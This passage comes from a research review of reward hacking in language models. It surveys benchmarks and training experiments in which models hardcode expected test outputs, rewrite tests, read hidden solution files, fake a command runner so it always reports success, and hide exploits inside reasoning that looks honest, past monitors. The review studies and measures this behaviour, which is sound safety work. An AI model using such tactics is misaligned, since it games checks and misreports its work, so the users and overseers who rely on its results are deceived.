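The abrupt change in Qwen and Kimi may occur because a prompt that gives the location of the solution looks like permission to read it. Effort is probably not the cause, because level 1 requires only one extra command. The decline across the higher levels is better evidence that effort matters, but models may either search less often when the search is longer or search just as often and fail to find the file. The exploit rate combines how often models search with how often they succeed, as initial probability does in training.

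Thaman made exploits harder with four changes that any benchmark developer could adopt. The table shows the average exploit rate with each change alone and with all four together.

| Change to the environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes that later steps must reproduce | 5.2% |
| Checks that the model carried out each step | 4.4% |
| No access to files next to the task | 4.1% |
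| Protected grading code and strict parsing of answers | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The fall of 5.7 percentage points is based on much larger counts than the changes in individual models. Across 13 models with about 275 runs each, exploits fell from roughly 230 to roughly 30. If the four changes had each removed their share of exploits independently, the exploit rate would have been 1.3%, slightly higher than the observed 0.8%. The 6.5% baseline is higher than the 4.6% average on the standard tasks, which suggests that this comparison used a different mixture of tasks.

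Some of these changes, such as removing a folder that contained answers, eliminate a loophole instead of making it harder to use, so the resulting fall in the exploit rate is not evidence that models weigh difficulty. The share of tasks that models completed correctly hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after), and in the log task the same o3 agent solved the problem as intended once the metadata file was gone. Models had apparently been exploiting at least some tasks that they could solve. The success rates do not show how many, because some of the original exploits had failed the hidden grading.

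Effort often comes up in the models' written reasoning. Of the exploits by models with visible reasoning, 72% included an explicit justification. One model justified altering a benchmark's settings as "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm". An effort-based account of the difficulty gap would predict this, although a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determined its choice.

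### Tasks with no honest solution

An impossible task is the most extreme case of difficulty because its solve rate is zero. If the difficulty gap alone determined behaviour, a model would exploit nearly every impossible task that has an easy exploit.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such tasks from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of short programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects. They changed the unit tests to contradict the written description of the task, either by altering one expected output or by adding a second test that conflicted with the first. They instructed the model to follow the description, and to stop and report the problem if the tests were wrong. Any program that passes all the tests therefore violates the description.

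When one expected output in the tests was altered, GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks. The honest solve rate was zero in both. The SWE-bench agent had tools and worked in projects with many files, while the LiveCodeBench model wrote a single file without tools. Tools alone do not seem to explain the difference, because GPT-5 still passed around 0% of the LiveCodeBench tasks when it had them. A contradiction may also be harder to notice in a large project, so some of the SWE-bench passes may have occurred because GPT-5 didn't notice that the test was wrong.

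Changing the instructions had an even larger effect, though it made neither the task nor the exploit harder. On LiveCodeBench tasks with two conflicting tests, GPT-5's exploit rate was 92% under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest ones. For o3, the same change lowered the rate from over 85% to 33%.

A model's other options also affect how often it uses an exploit. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a SWE-bench task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's exploit rate on tasks with conflicting tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Comparing only the intended solution with the exploit leaves out this third option.

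Laboratories run similar tests on their own models and publish results in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these exploit rates on impossible tasks:

| Task | Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Neutral | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
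| Using a graphical interface | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a graphical interface | Against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Neither model exploited more than half of the tasks in any of these conditions. Only Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface hacked more when the prompt discouraged hacking. The coding rates are all multiples of 2.5%, so each could come from as few as 40 attempts. In that case, the two models would differ by only three exploits under the neutral prompt (18 and 15).

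Some benchmarks contain nearly impossible tasks by accident. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, along with the test files and permission to edit them. In nine of the problems, the tests rejected answers that were correct according to the problem statement. For one of these, any pair of numbers with a certain property was a correct answer, but the tests accepted only 20250126 and 1. A model that works honestly is very unlikely to pass such tests unless it guesses the expected answer.

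| Agent | Hardcoded answers, 145 ordinary problems | Hardcoded answers, 9 faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0 | 2 |

The ordinary problems are at least as informative as the faulty ones. Codex submitted a legitimate but wrong program for 31 of them and hardcoded answers for only one, even though it could read a file containing the expected outputs. Being unable to solve a problem was evidently not enough to make it cheat. Claude Code's behaviour more often fell between these two. For 30 ordinary problems, it wrote programs that were correct only on some inputs, such as one that computed small cases correctly and printed 0 for large ones. Gabor and colleagues count these programs as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, so the measured effect of difficulty depends partly on how researchers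 define reward hacking.

The faulty problems also differ from ordinary ones in more than their solve rate. A model that finds a valid answer and then hardcodes the one the tests accept may not be doing anything its user would object to. Gabor and colleagues suggest that this is why GPT-5 hardcoded answers to 44% of their faulty problems but almost none of the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, where the expected answer was wrong.

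In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) report a result that seems to contradict the difficulty account. They inserted one wrong unit test into easy and hard LiveCodeBench problems and counted a model as gaming the task if its program passed every test. Of the eight settings, the easy problems had one of the three highest average exploit rates, and the hard problems did not.

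The difficulty of the exploit can explain this result. A model can pass the wrong test by adding a special case for it, but its program must still pass all the correct tests. On an easy problem, the model writes a working solution and adds one line, whereas on a hard problem it must either solve the problem first or hardcode every answer. Moving from easy to hard problems therefore made the exploit harder, while the honest solve rate stayed at zero. An experiment on the difficulty gap has to measure the difficulty of both the intended solution and the exploit, because changing the task often changes the exploit too.

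### Whether exploitation moves to harder problems

Exploit rates on a fixed benchmark can fall without a change in a model's tendency to exploit problems it cannot solve. Suppose a model exploits 10% of the problems it cannot solve and none of the others. If its solve rate improves from 50% to 80%, its exploit rate falls from 5% to 2%. On a new benchmark where it again solves half the problems, the rate would return to 5%.

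Gabor and colleagues found that, among Anthropic's reasoning models, those that solved more of the problems exploited less, and newer models exploited less than older ones. They note that because the set of problems stayed the same, they could not rule out that exploitation had been "pushed to harder tasks".

Thaman's results for the Claude 4.5 models fit this explanation. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 never exploited the standard tasks, but Sonnet exploited the hard ones in about five runs and Opus in about three. Neither increase is statistically significant alone. But if the true rates on standard and hard tasks were equal, the combined result of eight exploits on the hard tasks and none on the standard ones would occur less than 1% of the time, again assuming equal numbers of runs. A rate of zero on an easier benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model will not exploit a harder one.

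Impossible tasks can separate the two explanations because models can't solve them, however capable they become. If newer models exploit these tasks less often, something other than their solve rate has changed. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 exploited less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Mythos Preview exploited less than Opus 4.6. The decline in exploitation among Claude models is therefore unlikely to be only a shift towards harder problems. The improvement was smaller in OpenAI's models, and on the impossible SWE-bench tasks more capable models generally had higher exploit rates.

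### Longer runs offer more chances to exploit

Harder tasks usually take longer, and a model that spends longer in an environment sees more files, runs more commands and has more chances to come across a loophole. Its exploit rate could therefore rise even if it never compares the exploit with the intended solution.

A simple calculation gives the size of this effect. Suppose every tool call carries the same small chance $c$ of starting an exploit. The chance of at least one exploit in a run of $n$ calls is then

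$$p = 1 - (1-c)^n.$$

With 12 calls on standard tasks and 23 on hard ones, a model's two exploit rates should satisfy

$$p_{\text{hard}} = 1 - (1-p_{\text{standard}})^{23/12}.$$

The table applies this formula to each model's standard rate and compares the prediction with the rate that Thaman measured.

| Model | Standard | Hard, predicted from length alone | Hard, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
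| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 7.3% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.2% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.5% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 21.4% | 19.6% |
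| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 24.9% | 22.3% |

For the seven models that exploit most, task length alone predicts an average exploit rate of 14.8% on the hard tasks, close to the measured 14.5%. Their increase is therefore no larger than expected from nearly twice as many chances to exploit. For the six models that exploit least, length predicts about 15 exploits in total, but there were about 50. Thaman's explanation is that safety-oriented training suppresses exploits only while the honest solution remains manageable. The additional decoys are another possible cause.

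The calculation is rough because 12 and 23 are medians for honest runs that succeeded, an exploit can cut a run short, and the chance of an exploit surely varies between calls. It still shows that, for the models that produced most of the exploits, the benchmark cannot distinguish a preference for easier solutions from the effect of having more chances to exploit.

Wordle provides a better control because Roth and colleagues made it harder by allowing fewer guesses. A model with two guesses has fewer turns than a model with six, so a longer game cannot explain any rise in exploitation. They publish one model's reasoning at both levels. With two guesses, the model read the game's source code, planned to use the bug and then looked for a file with the answer. But the control is incomplete because file operations did not count as turns and the model could browse without limit.

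Other results suggest that exposure does matter. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of the earlier ones. The models often needed several games to find the solution file, but once they had opened it, they almost always did so again. A longer session could therefore produce many exploits from a single discovery. Claude Code tends to edit its program many times, and Gabor and colleagues suggest that with each failed test it gets more evidence that the honest attempt is not working and another chance to try something else. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions instead of one, the average exploit rate on SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests rose from 33% to 38%.

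Thaman also varied length directly by joining up to seven steps into a chain. Exploit rates rose moderately up to four steps, jumped at five and then levelled off. A constant risk per step would produce a smoother increase. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step because it is the first one the grader checks against data the model cannot see, so the model can no longer confirm that its honest work is correct. But each model attempted only five chains per length. The average rate of 8.1% at length five corresponds to about five exploits among 65 chains, too few to establish where the increase begins.

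Length is a form of difficulty if difficulty means effort per attempt. A developer who only wants a forecast can use length as a predictor whatever the mechanism. The mechanism matters for prevention because, if exposure is the cause, limiting what a model can see and do during a long run should help even if the problems stay just as hard.

### Differences between models on identical tasks

Task difficulty cannot explain why models exploit the same tasks at different rates. On Thaman's standard tasks, exploit rates range from 0% for the two Claude 4.5 models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. If the rates differed because the tasks are harder for some models than for others, models that complete fewer tasks should exploit more, but the correlation between success and exploitation across the 13 models is positive, at about +0.26. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest success rate (76.1%) and an exploit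 rate of 0.8%, while o3 had the second-highest success rate (87.9%) and an exploit rate of 11.8%. Success rates are an imperfect measure of a model's ability to solve tasks without exploits, because a run can be both correct and exploitative.

The rival explanation is that training gives each model a general tendency to exploit, and difficulty only gives the model an occasion to act on it. The best evidence for this in Thaman's data is the comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining. V3's later training relied mainly on imitating good examples, and its exploit rate on the standard tasks was 0.6%. R1-Zero's later training was reinforcement learning alone, and its rate on the same tasks was 13.9%.

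Training had a much larger effect than difficulty in this pair. Going from standard to hard tasks multiplied R1-Zero's odds of exploiting (the ratio of runs with an exploit to runs without one) by 1.8. Going from V3 to R1-Zero multiplied the odds by about 27 on standard tasks and about 7 on hard ones. The 27 is imprecise because V3 exploited only about twice, but even a factor of 7 exceeds the effect of difficulty in each of the seven models that exploit most, where harder tasks multiplied the odds by between 1.8 and 2.2.

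Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Their settings include a sales agent that cannot reach its quota with valid sales and a data-entry agent that has to summarise an article from an empty file. In all four pairs, the later model exploited more, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Many of the training problems were also coding problems, so training history could explain the larger increase there.

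These comparisons do not show which part of the training was responsible. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell how far the models were repeating exploits that had earned rewards in training and how far they had learned a general style of reasoning that leads to exploits. Differences in ability also complicate the comparisons, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to exploit them. Other changes accompanied reinforcement learning too. The DeepSeek models that Thaman compared differ in all of their later training, and one of the four pairs also involved training on preferences between answers.

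More reasoning did not reduce exploitation either. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of six models, and all six exploited more at high effort than at low effort, although the error bars overlapped for three. If models exploited mainly because they had not worked out the intended solution, more reasoning should have reduced exploitation. In several of these settings, however, no honest action earns a high score, so more reasoning could not have led the models to one.

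Models rank differently on different exploits, so a general tendency to exploit is not a complete explanation, and a model's rate of using one exploit is of limited help in predicting its rate of using another. Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on a wider set of games. The share of trajectories in which a model opened the solution file ranged from 0% for three models to 56.3% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the planted bugs less than any other model (8%) but read its opponent's secret instructions in 34.3% of trajectories in two-player games. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the bugs in 36% and never read the instructions.

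Pressure to succeed does not explain the effect of difficulty well either. Roth and colleagues told some models that they would be replaced if they lost. The threat made little difference overall, and Claude and Gemini exploited less under it. Instructions to follow the rules reduced exploitation in all five models, but no model stopped entirely.

A given model usually exploits more when the task is harder and less when the exploit is harder, but how much it exploits at any level of difficulty depends heavily on how its developers trained it. None of these studies controlled which exploits had earned rewards during that training. To separate the effects of difficulty and training history, researchers have to train copies of one model themselves and vary how readily each copy can find an exploit.

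## Training experiments that vary how easily the exploit is found

### Leaked answers that take longer to decode

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose prompts leaked the correct answer, and varied how much work it took to get the answer from the leak. In the easiest condition, the prompt stated the answer outright, such as 12. In the other three, it gave an expression that took one, two or three steps to work out, such as 3×3+3.

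With the direct hint, the model earned nearly the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each extra step of arithmetic slowed this down, but all four runs ended with a reward close to 1.0. Over this range, making the exploit harder delayed exploitation but did not prevent it.

The two-strategy model predicts the same result. An exploit takes over later if the model being trained tries it less often or if it works less reliably, but it still takes over if it succeeds more often than an honest attempt. Suppose honest attempts succeed 30% of the time and the model being trained gets each step of arithmetic right 95% of the time. A three-step hint then works 86% of the time, so the payoff gap is 0.56, compared with 0.70 for a hint that always works, and onset takes about 1.3 times as long from the same initial share. The hint would need 24 steps to work less often than an honest attempt.

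The experiment therefore gives little evidence about prevention, because even the hardest hint was probably much easier to decode than the problems were to solve. A better test would include hints that are harder to decode than the problems are to solve. The published curves also show reward rather than exploit rates, so some of the final reward may come from intended solutions.

Roth and colleagues found that trained models opened a hidden solution file less often when it was harder to reach, but those models were not being trained during the test. Once training rewards an exploit, a low exploit rate can be temporary. Delaying the exploit is still useful if developers stop training before the model starts using it, which requires them to know roughly when that will happen.

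Harder hints also made the exploit easier to catch. A 72-billion-parameter model monitoring the trained model's reasoning detected the use of complex hints but often missed the use of direct ones. Wang and colleagues observed that the trained model has to write out the calculation when a hint needs decoding.

### Measuring effort by cutting the reasoning short

The written reasoning can hide an exploit completely. In one of their examples, the model worked through a problem, reached a wrong result, then appeared to correct itself and gave the leaked answer. Someone reading the whole text would see an ordinary correction. Wang and colleagues developed a method called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation) to detect such cases:

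1. Cut the model's reasoning off at successive points.
2. At each point, add markers that end the reasoning and force the model to answer.
3. Score the forced answers. In mathematics, they sampled five answers at each point and averaged the reward.
4. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and compute the area under the curve.

If $\bar R(u)$ is the average reward when the model keeps a share $u$ of its reasoning, the score is

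$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 \bar R(u)\,du.$$

Here is an invented example in which both responses earn the full reward in the end.

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest response | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| Response that uses a leaked answer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

A high score means the model could have earned the reward without most of its reasoning. TRACE flags a response if its score is above the model's average before reinforcement learning.

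To check TRACE's flags, the researchers identified exploits separately, either by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one to see whether the model then failed, or by rescoring the response with a verifier that had no loophole. They measured accuracy with F1 (maximum 1), which combines the share of flagged responses that are exploits with the share of exploits that are flagged. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems with the answer disguised as a problem number, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for the 72-billion-parameter monitor. On programming problems whose prompts contained a solution, TRACE reached 0.6, while a smaller monitor stayed below 0.1.

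TRACE also worked when only part of the training data had a loophole. In one run, the verifier accepted any negative number as correct on half the problems. The models learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of the final answer. Their reasoning looked honest, but they also gave negative answers when cut off early, and TRACE's F1 rose above 0.8.

Reasoning length did not distinguish exploiting models from honest ones. Word or token counts would therefore be a poor measure of effort per attempt, because a model can write a long derivation it does not need.

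TRACE assumes that exploiting takes less effort than solving. The results support this for the loopholes tested, but the experimenters had designed those to be easy. TRACE could miss an exploit that requires a long calculation, and it could flag honest work on a problem that the model can answer immediately or reasons about for longer than necessary. The threshold also assumes that the model does not exploit before training. One small programming model stopped writing any reasoning, so TRACE had nothing to truncate. Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high scores during training would teach models to exploit only at the end of their reasoning, but they did not test this.

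TRACE cannot forecast which solution a model will learn, because its score rises only once the model has begun to exploit. It shows that learned exploits took less reasoning than honest solutions. The model may have learned them because they took less effort, but this result does not establish that.

### Planted keywords and initial frequency

Prime Intellect varied how often the model already produced the exploit. The experimenters trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one particular word. In the general design, the reward is

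$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{visible}} + w\,R_{\text{hidden}},$$

where $R_{\text{visible}}$ scores the stated task, $R_{\text{hidden}}$ is 1 if the word appears and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is the weight of the hidden reward. The prompt never mentions the word. Each run lasted 100 steps of 128 responses.

| Hidden word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half of all stories contain it |
|---|---|---|
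| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

The more common the word was at the start, the sooner it came to dominate the stories. "Tuesday" was in 47.7% of stories by the last step, and that share was still rising.

The exact shape of the relationship is uncertain. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/640, so the frequencies probably come from 640 stories. If so, "ocean" appeared three times, "copper" twice and "Tuesday" once. A word that appears once in 640 stories could have a true frequency anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%, so even the order of the three rarest words is in doubt.

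Prime Intellect reports that above an initial frequency of 1%, each doubling saves three to five steps, and that the relationship flattens below 1%. The table fits the first claim better than the second, because the delay from "copper" to "Tuesday" is far larger than any other. The replicator equation fits "forgotten" and "midnight", but at the same speed it predicts that "Tuesday" would reach half of all stories at about step 28. The equation for ordinary gradient ascent slows rare behaviour too much. It predicts that "midnight" takes 4.3 times as long as "forgotten", but the actual ratio was 1.6.

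Besides frequency, the words also differ in how easily they fit into a forest story. "Copper" fits easily, as in a copper key. To include "Tuesday", the model changed the kind of story it wrote, and the frequency of nine other tracked words shifted by more than five percentage points. A rare word may therefore take longer partly because it requires a larger change in behaviour.

Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe, which goes well beyond the evidence. At its starting rate of 0.16%, "Tuesday" would appear in about 20 of the run's 12,800 stories even if training never made it more common. An exploit with a starting rate of one in a million would probably not appear at all.

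*Which Loopholes Get Found?* includes a case in which exploits were too rare to take over. The experimenters trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with another language model as the judge. The judge sometimes accepted worthless answers, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". Before training, the model produced 14 kinds of such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses. At that rate, a 300-step run would contain fewer than ten of them. In three runs without added examples, no exploit took over.

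They then made the exploits more common by replacing some of the model's fine-tuning examples with examples of the exploits. Each kind of exploit made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they varied which kinds got which share so that it did not depend on how often the judge accepted the exploit. In the main comparison, none of the 112 combinations of run and exploit at the lowest share led to exploitation, compared with two at the middle share and seven at the highest. The trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), partly because one exploit usually crowded out the others within a run.

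The onset of exploitation depended on the number of rewarded exploits, which is the number produced times the share the judge accepted. Across the 12 main runs with exploitation, doubling the initial number of rewarded exploits per step roughly halved the time to onset. This effect is stronger than the one Prime Intellect describes, in which each doubling shortens the time by a fixed amount, so the form of the relationship may differ between settings.

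An exploit's initial frequency can also be misleading if the measurement combines several behaviours. In the environment where Deng and colleagues put example tests in the prompt, most programs that passed only those tests were at first ordinary incorrect solutions, and clear cases of hardcoding the expected outputs were much rarer. But hardcoding became the dominant behaviour during training. An initial exploit rate that includes both behaviours therefore mostly measures ordinary incorrect solutions, which do not become more common with training.

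Prime Intellect also kept the hidden word fixed as "silver" and changed how the visible task was scored. The model had to write a short text that met a list of requirements, such as using no commas.

| Scoring of the visible task | Visible reward during training | Steps until half of responses contain "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Must meet every requirement | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
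| Must meet any one requirement | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word "silver" spread most slowly when the visible task was moderately hard and the model was still improving at it. If only the difficulty gap mattered, it would have spread most slowly on the easiest task. A likely reason is that the model can complete the visible task and include "silver" in the same response. When every response in a group earns the same visible reward, either because the task is easy or because it is too hard to earn any, only the hidden word makes some responses score higher than others. The result is more relevant to exploits that a model can add to a correct answer than to exploits that replace one.

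### Cheating examples in fine-tuning data

An exploit's difficulty depends on what the model has already learned. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment based on an arithmetic game in which the model must combine several numbers to reach a target, using each exactly once. The model can edit both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test that checks its answer, so it can pass by solving the problem, rewriting the test or changing the target.

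Eight models were first trained with reinforcement learning alone. Only two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the environment. The other six got better at the actual task.

They then fine-tuned the resistant models on solutions written by o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, before reinforcement learning. They kept only solutions that passed the test, as developers often do. Of the 15,599 remaining solutions, about 190 (1.2%) had passed by cheating. o4-mini sometimes cheated without being asked to when it could not find a solution.

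The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B exploited the environment in over 96% of their responses. To check whether the cheating examples were responsible, Khalifa and colleagues removed all of them, about 190, from the fine-tuning data and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again. Exploitation then stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems. This is strong evidence that the cheating examples changed the outcome for this model.

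Exploit rates that look like zero can still differ enough to matter for training. Each training step used 32 problems with eight rollouts each, or 256 rollouts if every problem counts separately. If fine-tuning raised the exploit rate to 1%, there would be two or three exploits to reinforce at every step, compared with one about every 390 steps at a rate of one in 100,000. Importance sampling, which draws samples from a model that exploits more often and corrects for the difference, can help estimate such low rates.

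The effect varied between models. Llama 3.1-8B saw the same examples but used the exploit in almost no responses throughout training, and Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Larger models may be more susceptible, but the difference could also come from how the models were trained. Khalifa and colleagues updated all the parameters of the smaller models and trained the larger ones with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters.

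Another experiment varied the share of cheating examples in three small models, keeping the total number of examples at 2,000. Exploitation began later with 5% cheating examples than with 10% or 20%. In Llama 3.2-3B, all three shares led to a final exploit rate of about 80%, so a smaller share only delayed exploitation. In the two Qwen models, the 5% share also led to a lower final rate over the period tested.

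One of those results suggests that fine-tuning can affect both sides of the difficulty gap. Qwen2.5-3B exploited the shortcut about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, but levelled off at about 19% after fine-tuning on data with 5% cheating examples. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different measurements. The other 95% of the examples showed how to solve the problems, which probably made the intended solution easier.

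The examples also influenced which exploit the models learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen examples of o4-mini cheating, rewrote the test in nearly all of its exploits. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach and never changed the test. Both exploits were available to both models, but which one was easier to find seems to have depended on their training.

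Training in this environment also increased exploitation elsewhere. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, another language model reviewed the solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests. It judged 38% of them to be exploits, compared with 3% before any of this training. Most of the described cases involved hardcoding the answers to visible tests, a different technique from rewriting the tests.

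### Knowledge from documents and prompts

Developers can also tell a model about an exploit without showing it complete solutions that use the exploit. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude models knowledge of exploits through synthetic documents or the prompt, then trained the models in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train Claude. Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover exploits without such help. If so, the main obstacle was finding or trying the exploits, since they earned a high reward once the model used them.

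Documents may teach a model a technique for cheating, or make it more inclined to cheat in general. Anthropic designed an earlier experiment to test the second possibility. Its documents describe a fictional Claude as exploiting rewards either often or never, but do not demonstrate any exploits.

An informal *research note on negated reward hacking* gives some evidence for the second possibility. The experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B and 103 programming problems with faulty tests. One group of models read documents describing three exploits, two of which worked in this environment. Another group read the same documents with warnings that the content was false. Both groups exploited the tests during reinforcement learning, while models that had read neither version did not. But the models that exploited the tests mostly did so by hardcoding the expected answers, which was easier than using the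 exploits in the documents.

The evidence is weak because each group had only two runs. The models that were not fine-tuned on documents also spent most of their training learning to follow the required format and keep their reasoning short. The fine-tuned models followed these instructions better from the start, which may have given them more opportunity to learn exploits regardless of the documents' content. Fine-tuning another group on unrelated documents would help show whether the content mattered.

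A warning in the prompt may make an exploit easier to find. In another of the planted-keyword experiments, Prime Intellect told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours while secretly rewarding the word "silver". The 1-billion-parameter model began using the word heavily at step 41 with the instruction and step 64 without it. A 3-billion-parameter model did so at steps 53 and 66, respectively. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made related words more likely, and that this outweighed the instruction to avoid them. The reported results cover only one run per condition, so the differences could be due to chance.

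### Differences between model families

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The group first tried to produce exploitation with reinforcement learning, mainly in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models. In an example run, the gap between the exploitable reward and a secure one grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that incomplete tests had missed.

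The group then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. Only some prompts included an instruction to look for exploits.

| Model | Exploit rate when asked | Exploit rate when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | About 35% | Below 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | About 35% | About 25% |

The two models were about equally good at finding new exploits when asked, but differed in how often they used exploits without being asked. A test of ability alone would have missed this difference. EleutherAI suspects that it explains why the Qwen models learned exploits so slowly in reinforcement learning, but had not yet trained GPT-OSS with reinforcement learning in this environment, so could not confirm this.

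Qwen 3 models do learn exploits in some environments. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the LeetCode environment in every run without countermeasures, and Qwen3-8B learned to exploit Countdown-Code after fine-tuning. The number of different exploits may partly explain the difference from EleutherAI's results. The same exploit works on every LeetCode problem, whereas EleutherAI's 26 exploits cover an average of about 29 problems each, which gives the model fewer chances to learn any one of them.

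Some models find exploits without being given cheating examples, documents or hints. Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 in varied, exploitable programming environments, and both models learned to exploit them, though the researchers helped them explore by choosing the order of the environments. Kimi exploited less often at the start and never found an exploit in the SWE-Fixer environment. Yudelson and Ivanov caution that Kimi's training settings may also have been worse.

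The experimenters designed one environment so that no single exploit would work on every problem, but GPT-OSS found one that did. It learned to replace the program that runs commands with a fake one that always reports success, which bypassed the tests on any problem. An environment that seems to its designer to require many difficult exploits may therefore require only one easy one.

The trained models were less successful in some unfamiliar environments. In a maze task, they could have discovered that the reward function was exploitable by looking through the file system. They usually did not look, but the few times a model found the exploit, it used it successfully. In other environments, the models often tried the first exploit they thought of and stopped. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a small penalty on response length may have discouraged exploration. A model that readily uses the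 exploits it finds can therefore still have difficulty finding them.

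## Forecasting exploitation before and early in training

A forecast of exploitation has to cover both how often a model finds an exploit and how quickly training makes it more common. Researchers have tried counting exploits in samples from the initial model, estimating the rates of exploits too rare to count this way, questioning the model during training, and simulating the whole training run.

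### Sampling from the initial model

The simplest approach is to sample responses before training and count how many solve the task and how many use an exploit. Wong and colleagues sampled only 16 answers per problem, which is enough to estimate the average solve rate on their LeetCode problems to within a percentage point, but too few to estimate the rate on a single problem reliably. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, 16 answers will contain no solution nearly one time in five.

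Some exploits are just as easy to count. Wong and colleagues also built a medical chat environment in which the model earns half the reward for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis that the patient suggests. The model already does this before training, so a small sample reveals it. Rarer exploits require far more samples:

| True exploit rate | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing one | Samples for ten on average |
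|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 10 million |

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, give a figure of about a million samples for an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000. That many samples would contain about ten occurrences on average, which leaves a standard error of about 32% of the rate.

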